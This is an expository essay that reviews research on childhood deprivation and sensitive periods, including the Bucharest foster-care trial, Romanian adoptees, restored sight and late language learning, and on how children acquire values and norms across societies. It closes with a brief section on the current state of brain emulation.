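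Earlier studies of children from orphanages generally found that those adopted at older ages had lower IQs, according to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*. But families may have chosen the healthiest babies first, in which case the children adopted later would have had lower IQs anyway.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by choosing at random which children went to foster families. Starting in 2001, its researchers screened 187 children in the city's six institutions for young children and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The other 136 were 6 to 31 months old and had lived in institutions since birth or soon after. They had food and shelter, but few adults to respond to them, and they ate, slept and used the toilet on the same schedule. The researchers drew the children's numbers from a hat, sending half to foster families and leaving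 half in "care as usual". Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the project recruited and paid 56 families.

Romanian authorities could still move any child out of an institution, and by the age of four and a half, only 20 of the 68 children in the care-as-usual group lived in one. The researchers compared the groups as originally assigned, so the trial mostly compares children who joined a family early with children who joined one later.

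The table shows average scores on intelligence tests. The first row uses a test of infant development, which is scored in a similar way.

| Age at test | Care as usual | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3½ years | 77.1 | 85.7 | 103.4 |
| 4½ years | 73.3 | 81.0 | 109.3 |
| 18 years | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |

*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports the scores at 18 and estimates that foster care raised them by 9 points. Children were assigned to foster care at random, so this is good evidence that family care caused the difference. Foster care closed less than a third of the gap with children who had never lived in an institution. However, those children were not part of the random assignment and had weighed about 570 grams more at birth, so some of the remaining gap may have existed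 before the institutions had any effect.

The project aimed to improve children's relationships, not their IQ. In a statistical analysis, the quality of care that researchers observed in early childhood accounted for about half of the effect on IQ at 18. This is weaker evidence than the main result because a more responsive child may also draw better care from adults.

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combined 7,088 observations of children up to the ages of 16 to 18. Foster care had its largest effect on reactive attachment disorder, in which a child rarely seeks comfort from anyone, reducing symptoms by 0.61 standard deviations. It also reduced indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers (by 0.35) and anxiety and depression (by 0.22), but had no clear effect on attention problems. Caregivers supplied many of these ratings, and foster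 parents may have judged their children more generously than institution staff did.

Later follow-ups also point to partial recovery. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports a benefit at 16, while PsyPost's *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* describes lasting difficulties with everyday skills at 18.

### Age at placement

Children who joined foster families earlier did better at first. At three and a half, the average score was 94 for those placed before 18 months, 89 for those placed between 18 and 24 months, and about 80 for those placed later. A year later, the differences between these groups were no longer statistically significant. At age 18, each month of delay in placement was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower, a result of borderline significance (p = 0.050).

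In early childhood, children placed in foster families earlier had slightly fewer psychiatric symptoms, including those of attachment disorders, but this advantage had disappeared by age eight. All the foster children had joined families by 33 months, so this does not show that placement at age ten would work equally well.

These comparisons cannot separate the timing of deprivation from its duration, so they do not establish a sensitive period in the first two years. A child placed at 24 months had missed family life at an early age, but had also missed twice as much of it as a child placed at 12 months. Harm that built up steadily, without any sensitive period, would produce the same pattern. The researchers also did not assign the age of placement at random.

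Some evidence suggests that later childhood mattered too. By the last assessment, 57 percent of the foster children had left their original foster family. In adolescence, those who had stayed scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than those who had left on the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity. The two groups had looked similar at the start of the trial, though children with more problems may have been more likely to lose their placement.

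### Callousness

According to the review *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, young people who have lived in foster care or institutions have, on average, more callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. The studies it covers did not measure these traits before children entered care, so they cannot show whether care, earlier mistreatment or inherited temperament was responsible.

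The Bucharest researchers had a better comparison. At about age 12, children who had lived in institutions scored higher on these traits than others. Boys assigned to foster care scored lower than boys assigned to care as usual, but girls showed no such benefit. The boys' lower scores were linked to how foster parents responded when a child was upset, not to how warm they were in general. This suggests that responsive care helps children develop concern for others, but an effect found in only one sex could easily be due to chance.

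### Children adopted from Romania

After Romania's communist regime fell in 1989, British families adopted many children from its institutions, where children were often malnourished and confined to cots. The English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed 165 of these adopted children, along with 52 children adopted within Britain before the age of six months. The study did not assign children at random, but *Do natural experiments have an important future* argues that selection was hardly a problem, because the children entered institutions very young and almost none left before the regime fell. How long a child stayed therefore depended mainly on when the child was born.

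In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) assessed the adoptees at ages 22 to 25. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution were much like the British adoptees. Those who had stayed longer continued to have more symptoms of autism, inattention and overactivity, and were more often overfamiliar with strangers. In this longer-stay group, 36 percent were unemployed, compared with 14 percent of the British adoptees. A fifth of the longer-stay group had shown none of the main problems at any age.

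Six months looks like a threshold, and the results suggest that babies can recover from a few bad months. But 21 of the 67 children in the low-deprivation group had come directly from their homes and had never lived in an institution, so they provide no evidence of recovery from one. King's College London's *Deprivation in early childhood can affect mental health in adulthood* acknowledges that the study also can't identify a sensitive period. Most of the children entered institutions in their first weeks, so their age when they left was almost the same as the time they had spent there.

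Intelligence recovered more than social behaviour did. At six and eleven, children from the longer-deprived group were far more likely than British adoptees to have an IQ below 80, but by adulthood this difference had disappeared. However, *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (Mackes, Golm and colleagues, 2020), a brain-imaging study of 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones, found that the Romanians' average IQ was still about 11 points lower.

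The Romanian adoptees' brains were also 8.57 percent smaller. Each extra month in an institution was associated with a further 0.27 percent reduction, even after adjusting for height, birth weight and undernutrition. At that rate, it would take about 32 months of deprivation to produce the whole difference, but the average stay in the full cohort was about 12 months. Either the first months did more damage than later ones, or the two groups already differed when the Romanian children entered the institutions.

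The adoptees' adult IQs were much closer to normal than those of the Bucharest foster children. The adoptees had left the institutions earlier on average, and most stayed with the well-off families that adopted them, whereas many of the Bucharest children changed homes. The studies used different tests, so we cannot compare the scores directly, but the contrast fits the view that a good later childhood can repair much of the damage to intelligence.

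Some adult problems seem to be indirect effects of deprivation. Depression and anxiety became much more common among the longer-deprived adoptees only in early adulthood. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traces this to their earlier difficulties with attention and social behaviour, which made it harder to find work and keep friends. An emotional problem at 23 may therefore result from a lonely adolescence rather than from missing an experience that development required in infancy.

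The latest follow-up suggests that even the persistent problems can improve. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found that adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special education by age 11 improved more between then and adulthood. But children with the worst symptoms got the most help and had the most room to improve. In the simplest analysis, even bullying and family difficulties were associated with falling symptoms, which presumably reflects how severe the symptoms were to begin with. The link with professional help was about as strong for children with mild autism symptoms as for those with severe ones, so initial severity may not explain all of it.

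### Sight restored late

Children in an institution lack touch, conversation, play and familiar adults all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these matters. The deprivation is much more specific in babies born with dense cataracts, who can tell light from dark but cannot see patterns until a surgeon removes the clouded lenses.

Some babies cannot see patterns until months after birth. When they first can, their vision is about as blurred as a newborn's, whatever their age, but it improves measurably within an hour. Growing older without seeing patterns had evidently not sharpened their vision, but their brains were ready to use patterns as soon as they could see them.

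Some deficits appear only years later. People who could not see patterns for their first few months can later tell faces apart by the shape of the eyes or mouth, but have trouble noticing small differences in the spacing between these features. Children do not normally become good at noticing spacing until well after infancy. Early sight therefore seems to prepare the brain for a skill that develops much later, and years of looking at faces do not fully make up for missing that early sight.

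Project Prakash, which provides eye surgery to blind children in India, has let researchers study much longer delays. In a 2011 experiment, five patients aged 8 to 17 felt an object and then tried to pick it out by sight from a pair. Soon after surgery they did little better than chance, although they could match objects well by sight alone or by touch alone. Those the researchers retested had improved greatly within about a week. Children thus need experience to link sight with touch, but they can still learn to do so quickly at a late age.

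Children who have surgery after many years of blindness usually gain useful sight, but their ability to see fine detail recovers less well and remains far below normal. The outcome depends on whether one or both eyes are affected, as well as on timing. A cataract in one eye can harm that eye's vision more than cataracts in both eyes would, because the good eye takes over more of the visual cortex, as in the young animals with one eye covered. Doctors therefore cover the good eye for part of the day.

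### A first language learned late

Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom do not know a sign language. Some of these children have little access to any full language until they start school or later, although they may have loving families and plenty to see and do. They therefore provide a better test of what language experience contributes than children from institutions do.

The psychologist Elissa Newport tested deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language at birth, between the ages of four and six, or after twelve. All of them had mastered its basic word order. But even after thirty years of daily use, the later they had started, the less consistently they used its more complex grammar, such as the changes in a verb's movement that alter its meaning.

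People who learn sign language late could sign less well because they are older, or because they had little language early in life. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing people who had learned to sign at similarly late ages. Some were born deaf and had known little language before. Others had grown up hearing and speaking English, then lost their hearing. The second group signed much better. Mayberry and colleagues also found that deaf people who had signed from early childhood later learned English about as well as hearing people who had first spoken another language.

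The brain seems to need some language early on, but it does not matter much whether that language is spoken or signed. People can still learn vocabulary and simple sentences for many years, but a late start affects complex grammar the most. Deaf children without early language often have poorer schooling too, which could explain some of the difference between early and late learners.

### Babies who meet the world early

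Preterm babies offer a test of early experience, because they see light and hear clear speech weeks before full-term babies conceived at the same time. Suppose full-term babies reach a milestone four months after birth. A baby born two months early should also reach it four months after birth if the milestone depends on experience, but six months after birth if it depends on how long the brain has been growing.

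In 2012, Jandó and colleagues applied this test to binocular vision, the ability to combine the images from both eyes. They showed moving patterns of random dots to preterm and full-term babies and recorded from the scalp a response that the brain produces only if it compares the two eyes' images. The response appeared about four months after birth in both groups, so binocular vision depended on time spent seeing. In the same babies, the speed of the brain's response to a changing pattern depended on time since conception, so it followed the brain's own schedule of maturation.

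Peña and colleagues studied speech in the same year. Young babies can distinguish many speech sounds that their own language does not, and full-term babies become less sensitive to these differences between 9 and 12 months. Recordings of brain activity showed that preterm babies reached this change later after birth, at about the same age since conception as full-term babies, so their extra weeks of hearing speech had not brought it forward.

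Experience seems able to bring some parts of development forward, while others have to wait until the brain is mature enough. Preterm babies were late in only one of the two studies. They should have been late in both if they were simply slower at everything, and in neither if the brain were just waiting for input.

The vision result is more secure than the speech result. Illness and early birth tend to delay development, so they are unlikely to explain why preterm babies combined input from the two eyes so early. But they could explain why the change in speech perception came late, because a preterm baby slowed by medical complications would look much like one whose brain was following a fixed schedule. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing healthy preterm babies, but subtle effects of early birth may remain, as the lower school grades of Danish children born preterm suggest.

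The comparison is also imperfect because full-term babies hear muffled speech in the womb, while preterm babies may spend weeks in an incubator, where they hear humming machines and little conversation. The preterm babies may therefore have heard too little extra speech to make a difference.

### What counts as an ordinary childhood

Whether an experience counts as missing depends on what children usually get, which varies widely. Many families in rich countries arrange much of their day around their children. In foraging societies, caregivers respond quickly to a baby's needs, but older children generally have to fit into adult routines. They look after younger siblings, learn a lot from children of various ages, and by middle childhood can gather a significant share of their own food. In some societies, adults rarely speak directly to babies, but the babies still learn the language.

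Ordinary childhoods have also often been harsh. Surveys of foraging and historical societies suggest that before farming, more than a quarter of babies died in their first year and nearly half of children died before puberty. Mothers tend to give less care during famine and war. If children have faced such varied conditions for most of human history, natural selection should have favoured children who could develop adequately in many of them, even if children do better in safe ones.

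Care in the Romanian institutions fell outside even this wide range. A baby in a poor foraging family may be hungry, and several people may take turns looking after it, but it knows these people, and they carry it and respond when it cries. The institutions therefore probably lacked something that very different families all provide, so normal development is unlikely to depend on toys, lessons or parents who devote themselves to play.

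These studies also do not show that people need about eighteen years of input. Scurvy shows that people need some vitamin C, but not how much they need or whether an ordinary diet contains more than enough. The Romanian studies compared severe deprivation in the first few years with much better care. They did not compare twelve years of good care with eighteen, or test whether a child could learn the same things from more concentrated experience.

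These abilities also seem to need input for different lengths of time. Binocular vision appears after about four months of seeing, while grammar benefits from several years of exposure to language. The main evidence here that care in later childhood matters comes from the Bucharest teenagers who stayed with their foster families, but because nobody assigned stability at random, we cannot tell how many of those years were necessary.

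## How children acquire values

What people call "values" includes basic drives and social feelings, concern for particular people, local norms, and principles that a person endorses on reflection. For example, a person might feed a hungry child because the crying is upsetting, because the child is a nephew, because everyone in the village shares meals, or because they believe no child should go hungry. These four parts may have different sources, so an explanation of how children acquire one may not apply to the others.

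The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people follow because they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to follow it too. A person can hold a reflective principle without either belief, as when someone thinks slavery is wrong in a society where nearly everybody accepts it.

Social feelings appear first. Newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, although this may be contagion rather than sympathy. By their second birthday, most children sometimes try to comfort a person in distress.

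### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested whether babies also judge how others behave. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up, and another pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the baby both characters. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. In further tests, babies preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

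Luck is a poor explanation for this result, because if babies chose at random, at least 26 out of 28 would pick the helper in fewer than one in 600,000 experiments. But the babies may have been reacting to something other than kindness. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* points out that the climber bounced after reaching the top, which babies might have enjoyed watching. In the paper's experiments, when the climber bounced after being pushed down instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in this version did not point up the hill, so the babies may not have understood what it was trying to do.

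Later attempts did not reproduce the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together, then carried out a much larger test, reported in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. The 37 participating laboratories tested 1,018 babies and obtained usable data from 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of those who saw the climber, 49.3 percent chose the helper. Other babies saw the same pushes applied to a lifeless object, and 55.9 percent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 percent.

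The preference may still exist in other situations. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 babies a recorded puppet show over a video call. A bear kept dropping its ball, and one rabbit always gave it back while another always took it away. When both rabbits appeared together, the babies looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6 seconds. Twenty-two of the 24 looked longer at the helper. The babies were older than most of those in the ManyBabies study, the story was different, and looking is easier than reaching. Any of these differences could explain why the two studies' results differed.

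The preference was also fragile. In a second experiment with 48 babies, one rabbit acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once. Only 27 babies looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more, and statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether there was a preference. When the odd act came first, there was no sign of a preference. The babies also did not seem surprised by the change in behaviour. Real carers are much less consistent than these puppets, so whatever babies learn about the people around them probably comes from richer information than a count of good and bad acts.

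Even a reliable preference for helpers would not show that babies have moral values, because a completely selfish baby would also benefit from staying close to helpful people. Ruffman and Kong (2026), in *A sociomoral quarrel*, argue that moral behaviour begins only at 18 to 24 months, when children can distinguish themselves from others and so understand that another person is sad. It may begin slightly earlier. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, infants point out the location of an object that an adult is looking for at 12 months, and by 14 months they hand people things that are out of reach. But this kind of helping doesn't require children to give up anything of their own, and 18-month-olds share little of what they have even when the other person asks.

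### Fairness in seven societies

Children's willingness to make sacrifices for fairness develops later and varies more between societies. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided treats between the two children, and one child could accept the division or reject it, in which case neither got anything. Some divisions gave each child one treat, while others gave the deciding child one and the other child four, or the reverse. Children who rejected unequal divisions more often than equal ones were giving up treats to avoid inequality.

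In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them less than the other child. They did so by age four to six in the United States and Canada, but only by about ten in the Mexican village. Children came to reject divisions that gave them more only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and they did so several years after they began rejecting those that gave them less. Earlier Western studies had found that children rejected an unfair advantage at about eight.

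A child who rejects one treat so that another child cannot have four may just dislike being outdone, so the first result is not clear evidence of an inborn sense of fairness. Blake and colleagues take this possibility seriously, since earlier experiments suggested that spite motivates young children in this game. The second result may not be wholly a product of culture either, because refusing an advantage means giving up four treats instead of one. Some of the delay may therefore come from how much children are willing to give up, and not from a separate idea of fairness that they have yet to learn.

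The amount children gave up by rejecting an advantage cannot easily explain the differences between societies by itself, because the treats were divided in the same way everywhere. One possible cause is trade with strangers, since adults in societies with more of it tend to divide things more equally, and their children may adopt the norm. Western children may also care more about their reputations among other children. Uganda does not fit either explanation neatly. Blake and colleagues note that its schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, but they cannot show that this was the cause. Children in the other four societies may start rejecting advantages later, as teenagers or adults.

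### When children begin to share like local adults

Researchers have to compare children with adults from the same society to find out whether the children are learning local norms. *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013) compared 326 children aged 3 to 14 with 120 adults across six societies, including foragers, herders and city dwellers. When sharing meant giving something up, children in every society shared less as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged, and children moved towards the behaviour of the adults around them. When children could share without giving anything up, sharing increased with age in much the same way in all six societies.

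House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) then looked for the cause in a larger study, *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. They tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies. Each person could keep two rewards, or keep one and give one to an absent, anonymous peer. In Phoenix, 54 percent of adults shared, compared with 20 percent of Shuar adults in Ecuador and 20 percent of Hadza adults in Tanzania. Adults were more likely to share if they thought sharing was the correct choice. Regardless of their own opinion, they were also more likely to share if others in their society thought it was correct, as one would expect if they were following a norm.

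Before choosing, everyone watched a short video of a local adult thinking aloud about the two options. In the neutral version, the adult considered both acceptable. In six of the societies, some children instead saw an adult who called sharing right and keeping both rewards wrong, or the reverse. In one of the study's models, the video favoring sharing multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3, and the video favoring keeping both rewards multiplied them by 0.37. A child with a 40 percent chance of sharing after the neutral video would therefore have a 74 percent chance after the first of these and a 20 percent chance after the second.

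The ages in this table come from the studies of fairness and sharing above and from *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), which tested 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies.

| Behaviour | Age at which it appears | Differences between societies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to get less than a peer | 4 to 6 in the US and Canada, about 10 in Mexico | Present in all seven |
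| Refusing to get more than a peer | Late childhood | Present in three of seven |
| Following a new norm about sharing | Reliably from 6 to 8, but by 4 in Berlin and Phoenix | Similar development in all six |
| Sharing at the rate of local adults | From about 8, reliably by about 10 | Children diverge because adults differ |
| Punishing selfishness towards others | Middle childhood | Similar development in all six |

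House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop the same readiness to follow norms, which leads them to behave differently in societies with different norms. Consistent with this, children become more willing to follow a new norm at about the same age as they start to share like local adults. But two changes can happen at the same age without one causing the other, and the evidence that children respond more to norms as they get older is modest. The increase with age was of borderline statistical significance for the generous video and did not hold for the selfish one.

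The convergence also has exceptions. In Pune, India, and on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, older children shared less than adults did. Adults in both places were split about evenly on whether sharing was correct, so children may have had no clear norm to learn. Young children in Berlin and Phoenix followed the videos but did not yet share as local adults did. House and colleagues suggest that these children were doing what they thought an adult wanted, which is different from accepting a norm.

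Another finding they cite suggests that middle childhood matters for more than following instructions. Children who lived through civil war between the ages of 7 and 12 later divided things much more equally, and the effect seemed to last. Those who lived through it between the ages of 3 and 6 showed no such change. Exposure to war was not random, but families of younger and older children lived through the same events, so comparing age groups is more informative than simply comparing war zones with peaceful places.

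All this makes it doubtful that children start out generous and learn selfishness. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which three- and five-year-olds from seven cultures could share six or seven pieces of food with an experimenter. In four of the cultures, the most common response was to keep everything.

### Copying and enforcing arbitrary rules

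Children do not need a reason to adopt a local way of doing things. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included a useless step, poking a stick into a hole at the top. When the box was opaque, both species copied this step. When the box was transparent and they could see that the stick touched nothing important, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the step, but the children still copied it.

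Psychologists call it over-imitation when children copy unnecessary steps, such as those an adult adds when opening a box. Children do this even after an adult has warned them to leave out any silly extra steps. They may believe the steps have a hidden purpose, or they may see them as part of the proper way to open the box. The habit makes sense for a species that passes down a great deal of technique, because a child who copied only the steps it understood would fail to learn many recipes, tools and rituals that no one around it could explain.

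Over-imitation, or copying the useless steps in a demonstration, is common in many societies but stronger in some than in others. In a 2015 study in the Central African Republic, Aka forager children copied few of these steps, while Aka adults copied more. Children may therefore learn to over-imitate partly from how adults treat them, for example in societies where adults often give demonstrations.

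Children also enforce arbitrary rules on others. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues showed two- and three-year-olds a made-up game called "daxing", which involved moving a block in a particular way. When a puppet announced that it would dax and then moved the block differently, the three-year-olds objected, often in words such as "you have to do it like this". Two-year-olds objected less clearly. In later work, three-year-olds protested at departures from an arbitrary action they had seen an adult perform just once, and since nothing had suggested that the action was a rule, they had evidently invented the norm themselves.

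A child who enforces a rule is doing more than copying, since the puppet's mistake did the child no harm. But young children do not treat every rule alike. In *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*, Vaish and Tomasello take Jean Piaget's work as the start of the modern field. Piaget believed that children under eight or nine base their moral judgements only on respect for authority, but he relied on what children could explain in words. When asked simpler questions, three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even in a place with no rule against it, or if an adult allowed it, because hitting hurts. They already separate some moral judgements from what authorities want, years before they share like the adults around them.

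### Helplessness and relationships of care

If children learned values only as norms, it would not much matter that they start life unable to move around. Hammond, Torrance and Deneault (2026), in *The evolution of human infants’ helplessness*, propose a larger role for helplessness. Hammond explains the reasoning in an interview with Logothetis, in *Beyond the obstetrical dilemma*. It goes roughly as follows:

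1. Human newborns combine alert senses with a weak body. They can attend to people long before they can do anything for themselves.
2. A baby like this survives only if others look after it for a long time.
3. Carer and baby therefore have to interact constantly, and each has to respond to what the other needs.
4. Children who grow up in such relationships reliably develop concern for others, so genes do not need to specify moral ideas and adults do not need to teach them all.

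Hammond adds that helplessness "is not itself a form of morality". It only restricts how babies and carers can live together, and some psychological development follows from those restrictions. Hammond's argument, like Kliesch's hypothesis, is compatible with any explanation of why babies are born helpless, but it concerns how children come to care about people rather than how they learn from them.

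The argument depends on babies being alert as well as helpless, since newborn rats are also helpless and nobody expects them to become moral. This combination makes the hypothesis hard to test by comparing species, because no other ape has the same mix of senses and weakness as a human baby. The psychologists would need to compare human children with each other. Some babies are born with muscle disorders that don't affect their minds, and depend on others for every movement for years. If physical dependence itself fosters concern for others, these children should develop it at least as early as other children do, even after researchers control for the time carers spend with them. If only the carers' responsiveness matters, the child's weakness should make no difference.

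A second prediction is that if moral understanding grows out of care, babies should understand care before they understand kindness between strangers. Some evidence fits this. Infants seem to distinguish close relationships from merely friendly ones, and expect a large character in a close relationship to respond to a small one's distress more than the reverse. If so, the failure of the hill experiment would be less surprising, because its characters were strangers to one another and to the baby. But babies see large people comfort small ones every day, so they might expect it without thinking that anyone ought to do it.

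Studies of children who received little responsive care also provide a partial test of the hypothesis. Boys in Bucharest were less callous if their foster parents responded to their distress, which fits the hypothesis. But all of these children had been equally helpless as babies, so such studies can show that care matters but can't show whether helplessness does.

Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026), in *Social interdependencies*, offer a competing explanation of the link between care and morality. They propose that a minimal sense of "ought" first evolved in animal parents, and that species with stable social groups later extended it to friends and partners. On this account, the moral motive belongs to the parent and is far older than human helplessness, so each child might inherit it rather than build it from the experience of being cared for. Their proposal therefore leaves more room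 than the other for a child who receives adequate food and protection but no affectionate care to feel an obligation towards its own offspring later.

Babies' emotions may also have evolved to secure care. *The human fear paradox* (Grossmann, 2022) observes that human infants are more fearful than young chimpanzees, and argues that showing fear brings help from mothers and others. More fearful children also tend to notice fear in others more accurately and to cooperate more. If this is right, infants' dependence shaped human social feelings mainly through natural selection, so a modern child would have these feelings even if its own infancy were not especially dependent.

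### Immigrants and the age of arrival

Most of these studies stop in adolescence. People who move to another country show whether values remain open to change after that. Those who arrive as children usually end up more at home in the new culture, but they have often lived there longer. In *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011) separated age at arrival from length of residence by surveying 232 people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver between the ages of 1 and 50 and had lived in Canada for 2 to 39 years. The questionnaire measured how strongly people identified with North American and with Chinese culture, using statements such as "I enjoy typical North American jokes and humor".

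Identification with Canadian culture rose with time spent in Canada only among immigrants who had arrived before the age of about 14 and a half. By the study's estimates, a person who came at five gained about half a point per decade on a nine-point scale, while someone who came at 30 gained nothing. Identification with Chinese culture did not depend on age or time in Canada, so the younger immigrants had come to identify more with Canadian culture without identifying less with Chinese culture.

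The figure of 14 and a half is the age at which the rise became too small for this sample to detect, not the end of a sensitive period. The model assumes that the effect of time declines steadily with age of arrival, so a larger sample would probably have given a higher cut-off. The same researchers later surveyed 569 immigrants to the United States and again found that people who arrived younger identified more with the new culture (Chudek, Cheung and Heine, 2015). Patterns of acculturation also varied with immigrants' language and contacts, but the study found no evidence of a sensitive window.

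Children and adults also experience a new country differently. A seven-year-old goes to a local school and plays with local children, while a 40-year-old may work and socialise mainly with other immigrants. This difference could produce the whole age effect even if adults were as able to change as children. And enjoying local jokes is closer to taste and belonging than to morality. An adult immigrant might follow Canadian norms scrupulously, or come to share Canadian political principles, without ever feeling Canadian.

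### Twins and political attitudes

Twin studies approach the question from another direction, by asking why people within one country differ. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins on some attitude and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, then in the simplest model

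genetic share = 2(r₁ − r₂), and shared environment = 2r₂ − r₁.

If the correlation is 0.6 for both identical and fraternal twins, genes account for none of the differences and the shared environment accounts for 60 percent. If the correlation is 0.6 for identical twins but only 0.35 for fraternal twins, genes account for 50 percent and the shared environment for 10 percent.

In 2009, Peter Hatemi and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to political attitudes at different ages and found roughly this change. Genes had no detectable influence among children and adolescents, and the influence of the shared environment grew through the teenage years. In the early twenties, genes began to have a substantial influence among people who had left their parents' home, and this influence persisted through adult life.

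Genes probably influence political opinions through temperament, with people drifting towards views that suit them once they choose their own friends, work and news. Home therefore seems to shape teenagers' opinions, but not permanently. Twin comparisons have known weaknesses. Parents often choose partners with similar politics, which makes fraternal twins more alike and exaggerates the estimated effect of the home. People who leave home early may also differ from those who stay.

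A more important limit is that twin studies measure only differences between people. If every family in a country teaches that slavery is wrong, this belief will account for none of the variation between twins, even though everyone learned it. Hatemi's result shows that parents have less lasting influence on where their children stand within a society's range of opinion, but growing up in that society could still have a large influence on the range itself.

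### Content or capacity

Taken as a whole, the evidence could mean that childhood supplies the content of people's values, so that someone with a different childhood would want different things as an adult. It could also mean that an adequate childhood mainly triggers capacities, such as sympathy and the readiness to follow norms, and that later experience supplies the content. Language learning involves both processes. Early exposure to any language, spoken or signed, develops a capacity, but which language children learn depends entirely on the people around them.

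| Part of values | What childhood seems to supply | What can change later |
|---|---|---|
| Basic drives and social feelings | Little content, though early care may affect their strength | What arouses them |
| Concern for particular people | The first people, and probably the ability to form close bonds | New bonds throughout life |
| Local norms | Much of the content, especially from about six onwards | New norms, though adults may identify with them less |
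| Principles endorsed on reflection | Concepts, examples and first opinions | Most of it |

For drives and social feelings, the idea of a triggered capacity fits better. Babies don't need to be taught to be afraid or to want company, and children begin helping in much the same way in many places. The idea also fits close relationships, although a child can only come to love people it has met. Adults go on forming attachments to partners, friends and children of their own, so the lasting contribution of early care is probably the ability to form them. Some children who have lived in institutions are overly friendly towards strangers, which suggests that this ability can develop abnormally.

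Norms are the best case for the view that children need a long childhood to learn the content of their values. By about ten, a Shuar child and a child in Phoenix make different choices about the same two rewards, and each has learned to do so from other people. But children also changed their choices after a video lasting less than a few minutes, so a norm does not need years to take effect once a child is ready to follow it. That readiness may take years to develop. Children in Berlin and Phoenix had it by four, which suggests that experience plays a part, but it developed similarly elsewhere, which is also compatible with a fixed schedule of maturation.

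Studying people who moved countries at different ages would help to separate the two readings, which questionnaires about jokes and belonging can't do. Researchers could give the sharing game to people who moved at 5, 10, 15 or 25 and have all lived in the new country for the same number of years. If childhood supplies lasting content, those who moved after ten should still share at the rate of the society they left. If it mainly develops a capacity, people should match their new neighbours whatever age they moved.

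Neither reading fully explains how people acquire moral principles. A child who learns that hitting is wrong because it hurts has a reason that applies to people and situations no adult has mentioned. As children grow older, they learn new facts, weigh one concern against another, and sometimes conclude that their parents are mistaken. Many societies that once accepted slavery and torture now prohibit both, which could not have happened if each generation had only absorbed the norms of the last. Such reasoning starts from the concern for others and the examples that people acquire in childhood, but much of it takes place in adolescence and adulthood.

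## What a brain emulation could leave out

A brain emulation is free of the body's limits on human development, but how much of that development it could skip depends on what it contains and the stage at which it starts.

### How far brain emulation has come

No one has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as something that only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Childhood leaves far more in the brain than anyone writes down, so only an emulation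 in this strict sense would retain it.

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, and computer models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known activity of some circuits. But no method can yet record individual signals from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. Some teams have simulated networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons.

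Mapping costs have fallen to about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain. It also identifies a shortage of experimental data, rather than computing power, as the main barrier to better models.

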